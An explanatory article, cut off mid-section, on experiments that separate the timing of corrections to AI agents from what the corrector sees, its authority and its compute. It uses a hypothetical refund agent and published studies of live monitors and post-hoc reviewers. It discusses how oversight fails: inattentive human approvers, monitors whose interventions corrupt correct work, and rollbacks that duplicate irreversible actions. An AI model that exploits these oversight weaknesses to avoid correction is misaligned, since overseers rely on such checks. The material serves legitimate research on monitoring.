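# Matched-information experiments comparing in-loop and after-the-fact correction of AI outputs

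## What in-loop and after-the-fact correction are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, make mistakes that another model, a program or a person can often correct. In-loop correction, also called live correction, reaches the model while it is still working, so that it can adjust its later steps. After-the-fact correction, also called post-hoc correction, begins once the model has finished. Simply comparing the two reveals little about the effect of timing, because the two correctors usually also differ in what they see, what they can do and how much computation they use. Matched-information experiments make those factors equal and vary only when the correction arrives.

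All of this work involves two roles. The generator is the model or agent whose output needs correcting, and the corrector is whatever finds the errors and supplies feedback or a replacement. One model can fill both roles.

### A refund that goes wrong at step 12

In a hypothetical example, an online shop lets an agent, a language model with access to software tools, compensate customers for late parcels. A customer writes in about six late orders of €100 each. The shop used to refund 20 per cent of a late order's price, but cut this to 10 per cent at the start of the month. The agent handles the case in 40 steps. In the first 11, it reads the message and looks up the orders. At step 12, it searches the shop's documents for the compensation policy, opens the old version and misses the new one. It then checks delivery dates, issues six refunds of €20 between steps 20 and 35, emails the customer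 at step 39 and files a closing summary at step 40. The customer has received €120 instead of €60.

Researchers test agents on very similar work. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated retail back office where an agent must pick the current policy over an outdated one and notice a memo with an innocuous title that changes the promised delivery dates. A program then checks the agent's refunds to the cent.

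The ordered sequence of reasoning, actions and observations in one run is its trajectory, where an observation is whatever a tool or the environment returns. The part up to a given step is a prefix. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the prefix up to step t as

τ≤t = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ),

where o₀ is the first thing the agent sees and each later step adds reasoning r (if the system records any), an action a and an observation o. In the refund case, the prefix up to step 12 contains the text of the old policy and no payments. The transcript is the stored record of the trajectory. Many authors use the two words interchangeably, but the transcript is a file that anyone can copy, cut or reload, and the run itself may have moved real money.

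### Three corrections of the same mistake

A live corrector follows the case as it unfolds. When the search at step 12 returns the old policy, the corrector adds a line to the result telling the agent that a newer version exists and to read it before paying anyone. The agent opens the new policy at step 13 and issues all six refunds at €10. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that appends advice to a tool's result in this way, before the agent makes its next decision. Some live correctors have more control, such as the supervising model in *PILOT in the Loop* (AllSpark Team, 2026), which can queue guidance for a working agent's next turn or abort its run. Even good advice can fail to help. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) examines failures under LivePlan, a live adviser for agents that repair software. In nearly all of them, the advice was correct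 and timely, but the agent did not manage to follow it.

A second corrector might receive only the finished work. After step 40 it compares the e-mail and the summary with the current policy, finds the wrong rate and changes the compensation in both to the correct €60, but the shop's accounts still show €120 paid out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide to testing agents, separates the transcript from the outcome for this reason. An agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

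When the text is the whole product and nobody has acted on the faulty draft, revision can repair everything because there are no effects to undo. The method in *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti et al., 2026) splits a finished answer into single claims, retrieves evidence on each, and has a model rewrite the answer using that evidence. In the paper's worked example, the share of supported claims rises from 0.42 to 0.93.

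In the third way, the corrector also starts after step 40, but returns the run to its state just before step 12 instead of editing the ending. The corrector replaces the faulty search with one that opens the new policy, then lets the same agent carry on. The agent replaces the old steps 13 to 40 with new ones, paying €10 per order. Canale and Soulis apply corrections like this in their simulated shop, where restoring a run has its own controls.

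Researchers call both the second and the third way post-hoc. Canale and Soulis describe their restore-and-continue exercise as a post-hoc autopsy. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep agents running reliably, lists "rollback and re-execution" among the remedies that follow execution. Despite the shared label, restoring the run can reverse the refunds themselves, while revising the finished output changes only the text.

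It can do so only where the world cooperates. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, split an agent's state into what it knows and what it has changed outside itself. A developer can always roll back the first by cutting the agent's context short. The second depends on the action, and the authors sort actions into four classes:

- idempotent actions, such as reading the policy, which leave the world as it was
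- reversible ones, such as creating a file, which have an exact inverse
- compensable ones, such as sending an e-mail, which a follow-up can make acceptable
- irreversible ones, with a settled payment as an example

Returning the agent to step 12 erases the refunds in a simulated shop, but in a real shop the €120 stays in the customer's account. The agent may then issue the refunds again, because they are no longer in its context. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how restarts can duplicate irreversible actions in this way. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback mechanism.

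*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The refund fails the last condition as soon as it reaches the customer. Asking for €60 back is compensation, which has costs of its own and does not return the shop to its state at step 12.

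### Where the distinction comes from

The division by timing predates most of this work on agents. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that correct a model with automated feedback and sorts them by when they apply it. Training-time correction changes the model's parameters, usually before deployment. Generation-time correction guides the model while it is producing an answer. Post-hoc correction refines the answer after the model has produced it, without changing the parameters. The last two correspond to in-loop and after-the-fact correction, respectively. Training-time correction falls outside the comparison because it improves only future answers.

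The survey describes correction as a relation between three models. A language model turns an input x into an output ŷ. A critic model reads x and ŷ, or an unfinished part of ŷ, and returns feedback c, which may be a score or a written comment. A refine model takes x, ŷ and c and produces a repaired output. In generator-corrector terms, the language model is the generator, and the corrector is the critic, plus the refine model if the corrector also writes the replacement. Because ŷ is text, the scheme doesn't cover actions, such as a refund issued at step 20, and it gives no reason to distinguish rewriting an ending from restoring a run. Wang and colleagues later divided remedies into those applied before, during and after execution, a scheme that does cover actions.

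Researchers also draw the line between the categories in different places. In generate-then-rank, a model writes many complete answers and a critic picks the best. Pan and colleagues count this as generation-time correction, although they note that it must wait for the entire output. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) exclude it from self-correction because it refines nothing, and treat it as a competing method that self-correction should outperform. For a study of timing, the useful test is whether the generator can still respond to the feedback. Generate-then-rank fails this test because the answers are already complete when the critic judges them, so it is not in-loop correction here.

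Pan and colleagues mention a trade-off that complicates any matched-information experiment. Generation-time correction works only if the critic can judge unfinished work precisely, which is hard in a task like summarisation. A post-hoc critic has the complete output and can comment on it more freely, so earlier corrections tend to be less informed.

### Five differences between the correctors

*ReplayRCA* tests in-loop and after-the-fact correctors on the same failed runs. Its two set-ups show how much else usually changes when the timing of correction changes.

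1. They see different things. The live supervisor has the run so far and the action that the agent is about to take. The after-the-fact corrector has the complete run, which averages 66 steps. Everything that a corrector can see when it makes its decision is its information set.
2. Only one of them knows the outcome. Canale and Soulis tell the after-the-fact corrector that the run failed, though not why. They never tell the live supervisor how a run ends, and they mix in runs that will succeed, so it must also judge whether anything is wrong. The later steps and the news of failure are hindsight information, which only a finished run can provide.
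3. They may change different things. The after-the-fact corrector can replace one action at any step. The live supervisor can also replace one, but only just before an irreversible action such as a refund or an e-mail. Under these rules its first chance in the refund case would come at step 20, eight steps after the mistake. These limits are a corrector's allowed actions.
4. They compute different amounts. The after-the-fact corrector studies each run once. The live supervisor may have to look again and again, since a run contains 17 checkpoints on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 3,500 tokens (fragments of words) for each after-the-fact diagnosis. As a live supervisor it wrote about 1,000 at every checkpoint it examined, which comes to roughly 8,600 per run.
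5. They act at different times, one while the agent can still respond and the other after it has stopped.

If the after-the-fact corrector repairs more refund cases than the live one, the reason might be that it saw the six payments go out, knew there was a mistake to look for, or could choose which step to correct. If the live corrector repairs more, it may just have had more compute. The timing effect is the difference that remains when both correctors have the same information, feedback, allowed actions and compute.

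### What live supervision costs

Live supervision is slow and labour-intensive, so it matters whether the timing of a correction has an effect. The agent has to wait while the corrector checks its work. A person who approved each refund and the e-mail in the example would have to attend to one routine case seven times. Pan and colleagues name labour costs and the lack of instant replies as the two main drawbacks of human feedback.

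People also tire of checking requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the permission requests made by the company's programming agent. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 hired testers, replacing one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and their rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated live check stopped 89 per cent of the same commands, which suggests that the weakness was human attention more than live checking itself.

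Some live corrections are also unnecessary. Duan and colleagues examined 1,403 errors by agents working on websites and in office software, and the agents recovered from 725 of them unaided, often within a few steps. The refund agent might have found the new policy on its own at step 15. A corrector that waited would then have avoided an interruption and lost nothing, because the first payment wasn't until step 20. If the agent had found the policy at step 25, waiting would have cost the shop money.

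The case for correcting payments, deletions and messages to outsiders early hardly needs an experiment, since a warning cannot stop an action that has already happened. The choice is harder when the output is text, code in a sealed test environment, or anything else a developer can restore. Supporters of live correction can argue that an agent's early mistakes compound, and the AllSpark Team stress that a review after the run ends cannot redirect it. But a later corrector sees more, and where restoration works, it can still return the run to an earlier step.

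People who oversee AI systems have to divide limited attention between checking during a run and checking afterward, and Wang and colleagues describe current practice as mostly post-hoc. If an equally informed corrector does as well after the run as during it, overseers can reserve live checks for irreversible actions and review the rest later. If timing itself has an effect, waiting until the end loses a benefit that even a better reviewer could not recover.

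## How the performance gap divides into timing, information and compute

To find out whether timing matters, an experimenter has to know how the same task would have ended if the same correction had arrived at another moment. An ordinary run shows only one of these possible endings, which statisticians call potential outcomes. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe two by pausing an agent's run, continuing it from exactly the same state in two branches, and correcting only one branch.

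For a timing experiment, both branches receive the correction. Let Yᵢ(s, x, f, a, b) be the outcome of task i, 1 for success and 0 for failure, where

- s is the step at which the feedback reaches the generator
- x is the corrector's information set
- f is the feedback
- a is the set of allowed actions
- b is the compute budget.

If t is a step during the run and T is its end, the timing effect on task i is

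Δᵢ = Yᵢ(t, x, f, a, b) − Yᵢ(T, x, f, a, b),

and an experiment estimates its average over many tasks. Xiao and colleagues made their agent always choose the most likely next token, so each branch had one fixed ending. Most agents choose partly at random. For them Y is a probability of success, and one continuation per branch gives only a noisy estimate of it.

The two terms differ only in s, but the labels "live" and "post-hoc" do not specify x, f, a or b. The same problem arises in medical statistics, where *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* warns that an estimate becomes ambiguous when different treatments share one label.

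The definition measures time in trajectory steps, not clock time. If an experimenter waits a week, restores the run to step 12 and inserts the note there, the generator still receives it at step 12. In a late arm, the generator must keep its finished run and revise it, and must still be able to change whatever it could have changed at step t. A real shop cannot meet that last condition once the customer has the €120, so the timing effect in this strict sense exists only for work that the generator can undo.

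### A gap with the wrong sign

Suppose the refund agent handles many late-parcel cases in a simulated shop, where it can cancel or reissue refunds until a final check. The figures here are invented. Every arm has the same total compute budget, and the agent without a corrector uses the corrector's share to recheck its own work.

| Arm | What the corrector sees | When feedback arrives | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
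| No correction | – | – | 50% |
| Live | Steps 1–12 | Step 12 | 64% |
| Held-back feedback | Steps 1–12 | After step 40 | 56% |
| Full-transcript review | Steps 1–40 | After step 40 | 60% |
| Full-transcript review, told of failure | Steps 1–40 and whether the run failed | After step 40 | 66% |

In the held-back feedback arm, the experimenter stores the live corrector's note from step 12 and delivers it only after the run ends. The agent then has to find six wrong refunds, cancel them and write to the customer again, whereas the agent in the live arm could have paid the right amount the first time.

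A plain comparison of the live arm with the best-informed review gives 64 − 66 = −2 points, and a reader might conclude that waiting is slightly better. The intermediate arms split the gap:

64 − 66 = (64 − 56) + (56 − 60) + (60 − 66) = 8 − 4 − 6.

Delivering corrections early adds 8 points to the live corrector's score. It loses 4 points because it lacks access to the later steps, and 6 because it lacks information about which runs fail. These losses outweigh the gain, so the raw gap favors after-the-fact correction even though early delivery helps.

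It is still the right answer for a shop that must choose between these two arrangements as they stand. But someone has to know which runs failed before anyone can tell the reviewer, and a shop that can reliably check for failure is in an unusually good position. Without such a check, live correction does better, at 64 per cent against 60.

### The cell that ordinary use leaves empty

Leaving out the news of failure, the corrected arms fit a table of information against timing.

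| | Corrector sees steps 1–12 | Corrector sees steps 1–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback arrives at step 12 | 64% | empty |
| Feedback arrives after step 40 | 56% | 60% |

No amount of data from ordinary use can fill the empty cell, because steps 13 to 40 have not happened when a live corrector acts at step 12. To fill it, an experimenter has to record a complete run, show it to the corrector, and then insert the resulting advice at step 12 of a replay.

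*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with model "teachers" and a model "student". The student, a small model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), first worked alone through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. In one condition, a teacher read the recorded reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once. In the other, the teacher saw the whole recording, the final answer and whether that answer was correct, then chose where to insert its message. The experimenters cut the recording at the chosen point, added the message and let the student continue.

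About 25.5 per cent of the prefix-only teachers' interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4 per cent did the reverse, for a net gain of 0.20 per intervention. With hindsight, the net gain rose to 0.30, and the share of interventions that turned a right answer into a wrong one fell to 1.2 per cent. However, teachers with hindsight intervened on only 54 per cent of problems, while prefix-only teachers intervened on 90 per cent. Multiplying the gains by those frequencies gives roughly 0.16 extra correct answers per problem with hindsight and 0.18 without. Hindsight seems to have made the teachers more selective without helping more students overall.

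The prefix-only teachers intervened on average 18 per cent of the way through the student's reasoning, and those with hindsight 56 per cent, so these results also don't show the effect of hindsight at a fixed step. A cleaner test would fix the step and change only what the teacher sees.

Canale and Soulis's after-the-fact corrector also belongs in the top row, because replay applies the corrector's replacement action at an earlier step. Their comparison is therefore about when the corrector decides, not whether a generator uses feedback better midway through its work than at the end.

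### Why the shares depend on the order

Suppose a replay fills the empty cell with 72 per cent, another invented figure. The gap between live correction and full-transcript review is 64 − 60 = +4 points, which can be split by changing timing and information in either order. Delaying the feedback first and then revealing the later steps passes through the held-back arm and gives +8 for timing and −4 for information. Revealing the later steps first passes through the new cell and gives 64 − 72 = −8 for information and 72 − 60 = +12 for timing. Both orders add up to +4, but the amount attributed to timing depends on which change comes first.

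They differ because the factors interact. In the example, hindsight adds 8 points to early feedback but only 4 to late feedback, perhaps because a precise warning is most useful before the agent has built on its mistake. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme case from medicine, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither works without the other, so there is no single answer to how much of the cure is due to each.

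Forecasters have the same problem when they explain why two runs of a model differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that when inputs are replaced one at a time, their contributions always add up to the whole gap, but each input's share can change materially with the order of replacement. Its remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. In the refund example, the Shapley values are +10 for timing and −6 for information.

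Averaging over the possible routes avoids an arbitrary choice of one, but it also hides the interaction. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) distinguishes identifying all the interaction terms, of which n factors have 2ⁿ, from assigning one share to each factor. Timing, later steps and the news of failure are three factors, so there are eight cells and six routes, one for each order of changing the factors. The five-arm design fills four of the eight cells, which is enough for one route.

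The route that gives +8 is the useful one for an overseer deciding whether to check work live, because real live correctors have only the prefix. The +12 describes a corrector that knows what comes after the prefix, and the Shapley value of +10 partly reflects that corrector too.

### How much information and authority contribute

The example relies on the assumption that a corrector does better with more information. Support for this is mixed in experiments that vary the information but keep the timing of the correction fixed.

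*ControlScope* (2026) compared two reviewers who could each act once, at the same point in an agent's run, and had equal authority to replace its plan. One saw the agent's program and its earlier history, while the other also saw live results and the values the agent was about to use. Each succeeded on 12 of 17 pairs. The better-informed reviewer replaced the plan nine times, compared with three for the other reviewer, and this gained one task and lost another. With 17 pairs drawn from 11 tasks, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the extra information.

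The same work also varied what the reviewer was allowed to do. A reviewer that could replace the whole workflow and one with narrower authority produced identical outcomes in all 216 pairs. But the reviewers left the agent alone in 391 of 432 decisions, so the extra authority had few chances to make a difference.

More information can make revisions worse. In Reitich (2026), *Correction and Corruption*, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it worked from the task and the program alone, and 100 when it also received material written by another model, Mistral.

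A correction can carry new information but help mostly for another reason. Xiao and colleagues gave an agent doing simulated household tasks an out-of-date view of its surroundings, then let it look again four actions later. The second look raised success by 13.4 percentage points. When they ran the same query but hid the result from the agent, success still rose by 10.5 points, so most of the gain did not come from the fresh information.

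Comparisons between benchmarks usually change both what the corrector can see and how it is scored. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for spotting agent failures before, during and after a run, and notes that a low score can come from either a sparse record or a weak method. The tests at these three stages use different questions, labels and metrics, so their scores cannot isolate the value of evidence. One part of the benchmark can isolate it, because it gives the same methods a growing share of the same runs and keeps the labels and metric fixed. That part measures only detection, not repair.

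### Four meanings of "matched"

Experimenters who claim to have matched their correctors might mean at least four different things, so two of them can make this claim and answer different questions.

- They may match information at the moment of decision. The late corrector writes its feedback from the same prefix as the live one, even though the run is over. The question is whether waiting costs anything when it brings no new knowledge.
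- They may match total information by the end. A live corrector that follows all 40 steps has eventually read as much as a reviewer who opens the finished transcript. This suits an overseer who will read everything anyway and wonders whether to do so during the run or afterwards. It does not isolate timing, because the live corrector made its early decisions without the later steps.
- They may match the feedback text, delivering identical words at both times. The question is then about the generator, and whether it makes better use of a given message while it is still working.
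- They may match the corrector's policy, meaning the same model with the same instructions and the same rule for when to speak. Its words can change with what it sees. This tells a shop what would happen if it moved its present reviewer from live duty to checking finished cases.

In the refund example, matching the text gives +8, the difference between the live and held-back arms. If the same reviewer wrote the notes in the live and full-transcript arms, matching the policy gives +4, which is smaller because moving the reviewer to the end also lets it write better feedback.

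Causal theory makes a related distinction between controlled and natural direct effects. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) considers a treatment that also changes how much aspirin patients take. A researcher can measure the treatment's controlled direct effect by setting everyone's aspirin at one chosen level, or its natural direct effect by keeping each patient's aspirin at the level that patient would have taken untreated. If the treatment works only alongside aspirin, a patient who normally takes none has a natural direct effect of zero, but a controlled direct effect above zero when the chosen level includes some aspirin.

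Feedback corresponds to the aspirin. An experimenter who sends every agent the same stock message, such as "check for a newer policy", measures a controlled effect of timing, but that message is useless to an agent that has already read the new policy. The held-back arm is closer to the natural effect, since each case receives the note that its own live corrector wrote. Measuring the natural effect in medicine requires knowing what each patient would have done under the other condition, which researchers usually have to guess, but an experimenter working with language models can save the note.

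### Corrections, corruptions and the break-even point

Success rates conceal whether a corrector repaired many tasks and spoiled many others, or barely touched anything. Let A be the generator's accuracy before correction. The correction rate c is the share of initially wrong outputs that become right, and the corruption rate g is the share of initially right outputs that become wrong. After correction, a share 1 − g of the right outputs survives and a share c of the wrong ones joins them, so

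new accuracy = A(1 − g) + (1 − A)c.

Subtracting A leaves a change of (1 − A)c − Ag. Correction helps when (1 − A)c is larger than Ag, and dividing both sides by g(1 − A) gives the condition

c/g > A/(1 − A).

If g is zero, any correction rate above zero helps. Reitich derives the same identity and stresses how steeply the requirement rises with the generator's accuracy. It rises because a more accurate generator leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers that the corrector could spoil. At 75 per cent accuracy, a corrector must have a correction rate more than 3 times its corruption rate to help, and at 95 per cent more than 19 times.

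In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems and then solved them again after reading another model's worked solutions. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 errors but corrupted 114 of its 419 right answers, so its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent. Its correction rate c was about 1.5 times its corruption rate g, and it needed to be 5.2 times g for accuracy to break even. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 errors and corrupted 10 of its 173 right answers, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent.

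Accuracy before and after review is not enough to determine both how often a model corrupts correct answers and how often it corrects wrong ones. Reitich gives the example of an earlier result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and fell from 191 correct to 183. It might have corrupted 8 answers and corrected none, or corrupted 17 and corrected all 9 of its errors. When the experimenters let it revise only the wrong answers, it rose to 195. It must have corrected exactly four, since it could not corrupt any.

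The same threshold applies to live correction. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write it as p > d/(r + d), where p is the failure rate 1 − A, r is the correction rate and d is the corruption rate. Their live critic scored 0.94 at predicting failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet when it interrupted an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.1, success on a question-answering benchmark dropped by about 26 points. In a pilot on household tasks with the weaker Qwen-3-8B, the correction rate was about 12 per cent and the corruption rate about 56 per cent. At those rates, correction helps only if the agent fails more than 82 per cent of the time. This agent failed 89 per cent of the time, and its success rate rose by 2.8 points in the full test.

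Lowering the corruption rate may be the easier way to cross the threshold. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng asked GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it. Its corruption rate fell from 2 per cent to zero, and repeated self-correction went from losing 6.2 points to gaining 0.2.

The two rates also show where the points in the refund example could come from. Suppose the corruption rate is 12 per cent in the live, held-back and full-transcript arms, and the correction rates are 40, 24 and 32 per cent. With A at 50 per cent, the formula gives success rates of 64, 56 and 60 per cent. Telling the full-transcript reviewer which runs failed would stop it from changing the good ones. The corruption rate would fall to zero and success would rise from 60 to 66 per cent, even if the reviewer were no better at finding mistakes.

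If the same correctors work with a stronger agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the timing effect shrinks from 8 points to 1.6, because there are fewer failures for early feedback to fix. All three correctors that aren't told when the agent has failed now make it worse, and the raw gap between live correction and the best-informed review widens from −2 points to −10. A timing effect in percentage points therefore does not carry over from a weak agent to a strong one, even when every rate stays the same. In practice the rates may also change, since Reitich found that they vary with task difficulty.

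### How extra compute can pass for timing

The five arms had equal budgets, so compute contributed nothing to the gap. It could contribute if one corrector had the budget for a second round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the accuracy formula repeatedly to a single question, assuming that both rates stay constant across rounds. In the notation used here, accuracy then approaches c/(c + g). Extra rounds help while accuracy is below that limit, which is equivalent to the break-even condition.

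If this applies roughly to the refund cases, a second round would raise the held-back arm from 56 to about 60 per cent and the live arm from 64 to about 71. An experimenter who gave the second round only to the held-back arm would report a timing effect of about 4 points instead of 8, and one who gave it only to the live arm would report about 15.

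## Giving both correctors the same view of the work

To isolate the effect of timing, an experimenter has to give the live and late correctors the same information. Giving them the same file is not enough, because the late corrector can also learn from a database that has changed since step 12, a test that ran at the end, or the wording of its own instructions. The table lists the sources of information that must match when feedback on the refund case is based on the first 12 steps.

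| Channel | How the late corrector's view can differ | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | It gets the finished e-mail without the customer's message or the agent's instructions | Give both correctors the same task text |
| Visible reasoning | The stored transcript leaves out or summarises reasoning that the live corrector read | Save the reasoning as it appears and show both the same version |
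| Drafts | It reads the finished e-mail, which the agent had not begun at step 12 | Save every version and show only those that existed at step 12 |
| Tool results | It searches the shop's documents again and gets a different answer | Answer both correctors' searches from a copy of the shop at step 12 |
| Test or verifier signals | The program that checks the refunds has already run | Run the same checks on the state at step 12 for both, or for neither |
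| Outcome | It learns, or can guess, that the run failed | Say nothing about the outcome and include runs that succeeded |

The live corrector cannot see later steps, so the natural way to match the two views is to limit the later reviewer to what the live corrector saw. This is called prefix-only review. For example, the reviewer of a 40-step run might see only what existed at step 12. In outcome-blind review, the reviewer does not know whether the run succeeded. Neither condition guarantees the other, since someone might read only 12 steps but know that the run failed. Blinding a reviewer who reads all 40 steps is difficult because a late error message or customer complaint can reveal the outcome.

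### Cutting the record at the same step

If the prefix always ends just after an error, the cut reveals the mistake, and a corrector can do well by blaming the last step. When both arms use the same cuts, this need not favour either corrector, but it makes both look better than they would be in ordinary use. Including prefixes that end at harmless steps removes the clue, as does deleting labels such as "step 12 of 40", which also tell the corrector how much of the run is missing.

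Some mistakes cannot be detected from the prefix alone. Huang and Lim (2026), in *From Trace to Fix*, describe an agent that had to recover records from a database. Early in the run, a command that appeared to succeed deleted the log containing six missing records. The agent rebuilt the log, destroyed it again, and identified the cause only at step 95. A prefix-only reviewer would have seen a routine command with no error. If a reviewer of the full transcript finds this mistake and the prefix-only reviewer does not, the difference comes from information in the later steps, and a study of timing should not count it as a timing effect.

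Two correctors can also stop at the same step but read different amounts of what came before. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three language models judge, for every action in a 56-action run by a programming agent, whether the agent should pause, reflect or clarify something. In one condition the models saw the agent's three previous thoughts, and in the other they saw the whole run so far. Neither condition included later steps, so both are prefix-only.

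The amount of history made a large difference to one judge, GPT-5.4, which called for reflection at 3.6 per cent of actions with the short view and 32.1 per cent with the long one. An experimenter who gave a live GPT-5.4 corrector three thoughts and a late one the full prefix might easily mistake this difference for an effect of timing. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini never intervened with either view. Modgil concludes that the larger models needed the full history to intervene, but Claude called for reflection at 23.2 per cent of actions with the short view, which contradicts this.

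All of these figures come from a single run, and they are unstable. When Modgil repeated one of the Claude tests in the same configuration, the number of calls for reflection rose from 6 to 13. It is even harder to tell whether the judges intervened at the right moments. Modgil scored them against one person's labels, although three people had labelled the run. The three flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, but there was no action that all three flagged. Their agreement on where to intervene was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

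Modgil later published an erratum about another part of the work, in which a program estimated how frustrated a human would be in the agent's place. The error does not affect the judge test. None of the program's eight rules could register recovery from difficulty, so Modgil had mistakenly reported that agents showed no sign of it. The agents used language that suggested recovery in 21 of 218 steps. Two correctors given the same transcript can likewise end up with different information if software discards part of it before one of them makes a decision.

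### Keeping the outcome out of the review

Outcome leakage occurs when a corrector, or the procedure around it, uses information about whether the result is right that would not be available in ordinary use. Some early experiments on self-correction used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. Huang, Chen and colleagues challenged this practice in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). According to the summary in Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), they found that models could not correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying sometimes made the answers worse. The 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier work in which models self-corrected successfully using feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

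Using an answer key to choose which answers get corrected can make a useless corrector look good. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of four-option questions right, and its corrector replaces each answer it is given with one of the other three options at random. If the experimenter applies the corrector only to wrong answers, it fixes a third of them and accuracy rises to about 73 per cent. If the experimenter applies it to every answer, it also replaces all the right ones, and accuracy falls to about 13 per cent. The corrector is equally skilled in both cases, but the answer key reduces its corruption rate from 100 per cent to zero. Similarly, when GPT-4 reviewed its own school mathematics answers, its score fell if it could change any answer and rose if it could change only the wrong ones.

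Experimenters can leak the outcome without stating it. A reviewer who receives only failed runs, or who is told to "find the mistake", has good reason to change something. Canale and Soulis give their after-the-fact corrector this advantage openly by telling it that the run failed. For outcome-blind review, both correctors should see the same mixture of successful and failed runs, and their instructions should allow them to leave the work alone. A simple check is to ask each corrector to guess whether the run succeeded. If the late corrector guesses better from what should be the same prefix, it has probably received some information about the ending.

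Correctors can see some evidence of correctness without leakage. If a programming agent runs a test at step 12 and the test fails, a live corrector can see the failure, so the late corrector should see it too. Neither corrector should see the results of the hidden tests that grade the finished program, unless the question is what a reviewer could do with a reliable grader.

A late reviewer who sees neither the outcome nor the reasoning may achieve very little. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained small programming models partly by rewarding them for judging correctly whether a given solution worked. They then had one of these models write 10 solutions to each problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and review each solution 64 times. The reviewer saw only the question and the finished solution. Choosing the solution with the most favourable verdicts for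 each problem brought no improvement.

Ruan and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing reasoning, which fits the earlier findings on self-correction, but they report no test in which the reviewer could read the reasoning, so this remains a guess. Another possible explanation is that programs counted as correct in training if they passed more than 80 per cent of their tests, which may have taught the model to approve programs with small faults.

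The same model did improve, from 59.0 to 62.0 per cent, when it could reason for longer before answering. This gain does not by itself show that correction during the work is better, because the information and the allowed actions differed along with the timing. The model had its own reasoning in view and could write a different program, while the reviewer could only choose among ten finished ones.

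### One evidence packet for every corrector

Correctors that start with the same prefix can still end up with different evidence if they are free to investigate. In the refund case, one might open the new policy while the other rereads the old one. An experimenter can prevent this by collecting the evidence in advance and giving every corrector the same packet.

Huang and Lim gave every fixer the same fault packet for each of 120 failed agent runs. The packet listed the past events most likely to have caused the problem, the evidence for them, the task requirements they might affect and checks that could test the diagnosis. The experimenters had the fault verified independently, then froze the packet. Every fixer began from the same failed state, with the same tools, permitted actions and budget. After the repair, the same agent continued the task, and the benchmark's own verifier scored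 the result. Because every fixer worked from the same diagnosis, the comparison doesn't reward a fixer for diagnosing the fault better or penalise it for someone else's bad diagnosis.

Completion rates still varied by more than 30 points, even though every method started with the same information. The agent completed 35.0 per cent of the tasks when it continued from the failed state, and 42.5 per cent with the help of a fresh fixer. It completed 67.5 per cent with Huang and Lim's method, which plans two steps ahead, and 61.7 per cent with a simpler method that chose the most informative checks but kept some budget for repairs. A timing experiment therefore needs the same corrector in both arms as well as the same packet.

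The fixers could also spend part of their budget on further checks, so the packet equalised only what they knew at the start. An experimenter could match their information more strictly by forbidding further checks or running a fixed set of them for everyone.

A second experiment by Huang and Lim suggests that how much good information helps depends on the corrector that receives it. On 60 tasks, they tested a baseline diagnosis and their own better one, each with a baseline fixer and with their own stronger one. The better diagnosis rescued 7 more tasks with the baseline fixer and 13 more with the stronger fixer. If this holds more generally, a timing effect measured with a sparse packet may change when the packet improves.

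Stored evidence can also go out of date, for example when an agent edits a file after a test has passed. Huang and Lim's system records which version of a file or other resource each piece of evidence describes, and stops relying on the evidence when that version changes. Without this rule, recovery fell from 67.5 to 58.3 per cent.

In the refund case, a packet from step 12 would still describe the policy correctly after step 40, but it would not include the six payments. Adding them would give the late corrector information that the live one never had, but leaving them out makes the late corrector's job harder, which is one of the disadvantages of waiting.

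All of Huang and Lim's fixers start after a failure, so their experiment does not measure the effect of timing. Their packets also contain hindsight information, because the diagnosis draws on the failed run. To adapt the design, an experimenter would have to build each packet from the prefix alone and give it to the same corrector in both arms.

### The same words in a different role

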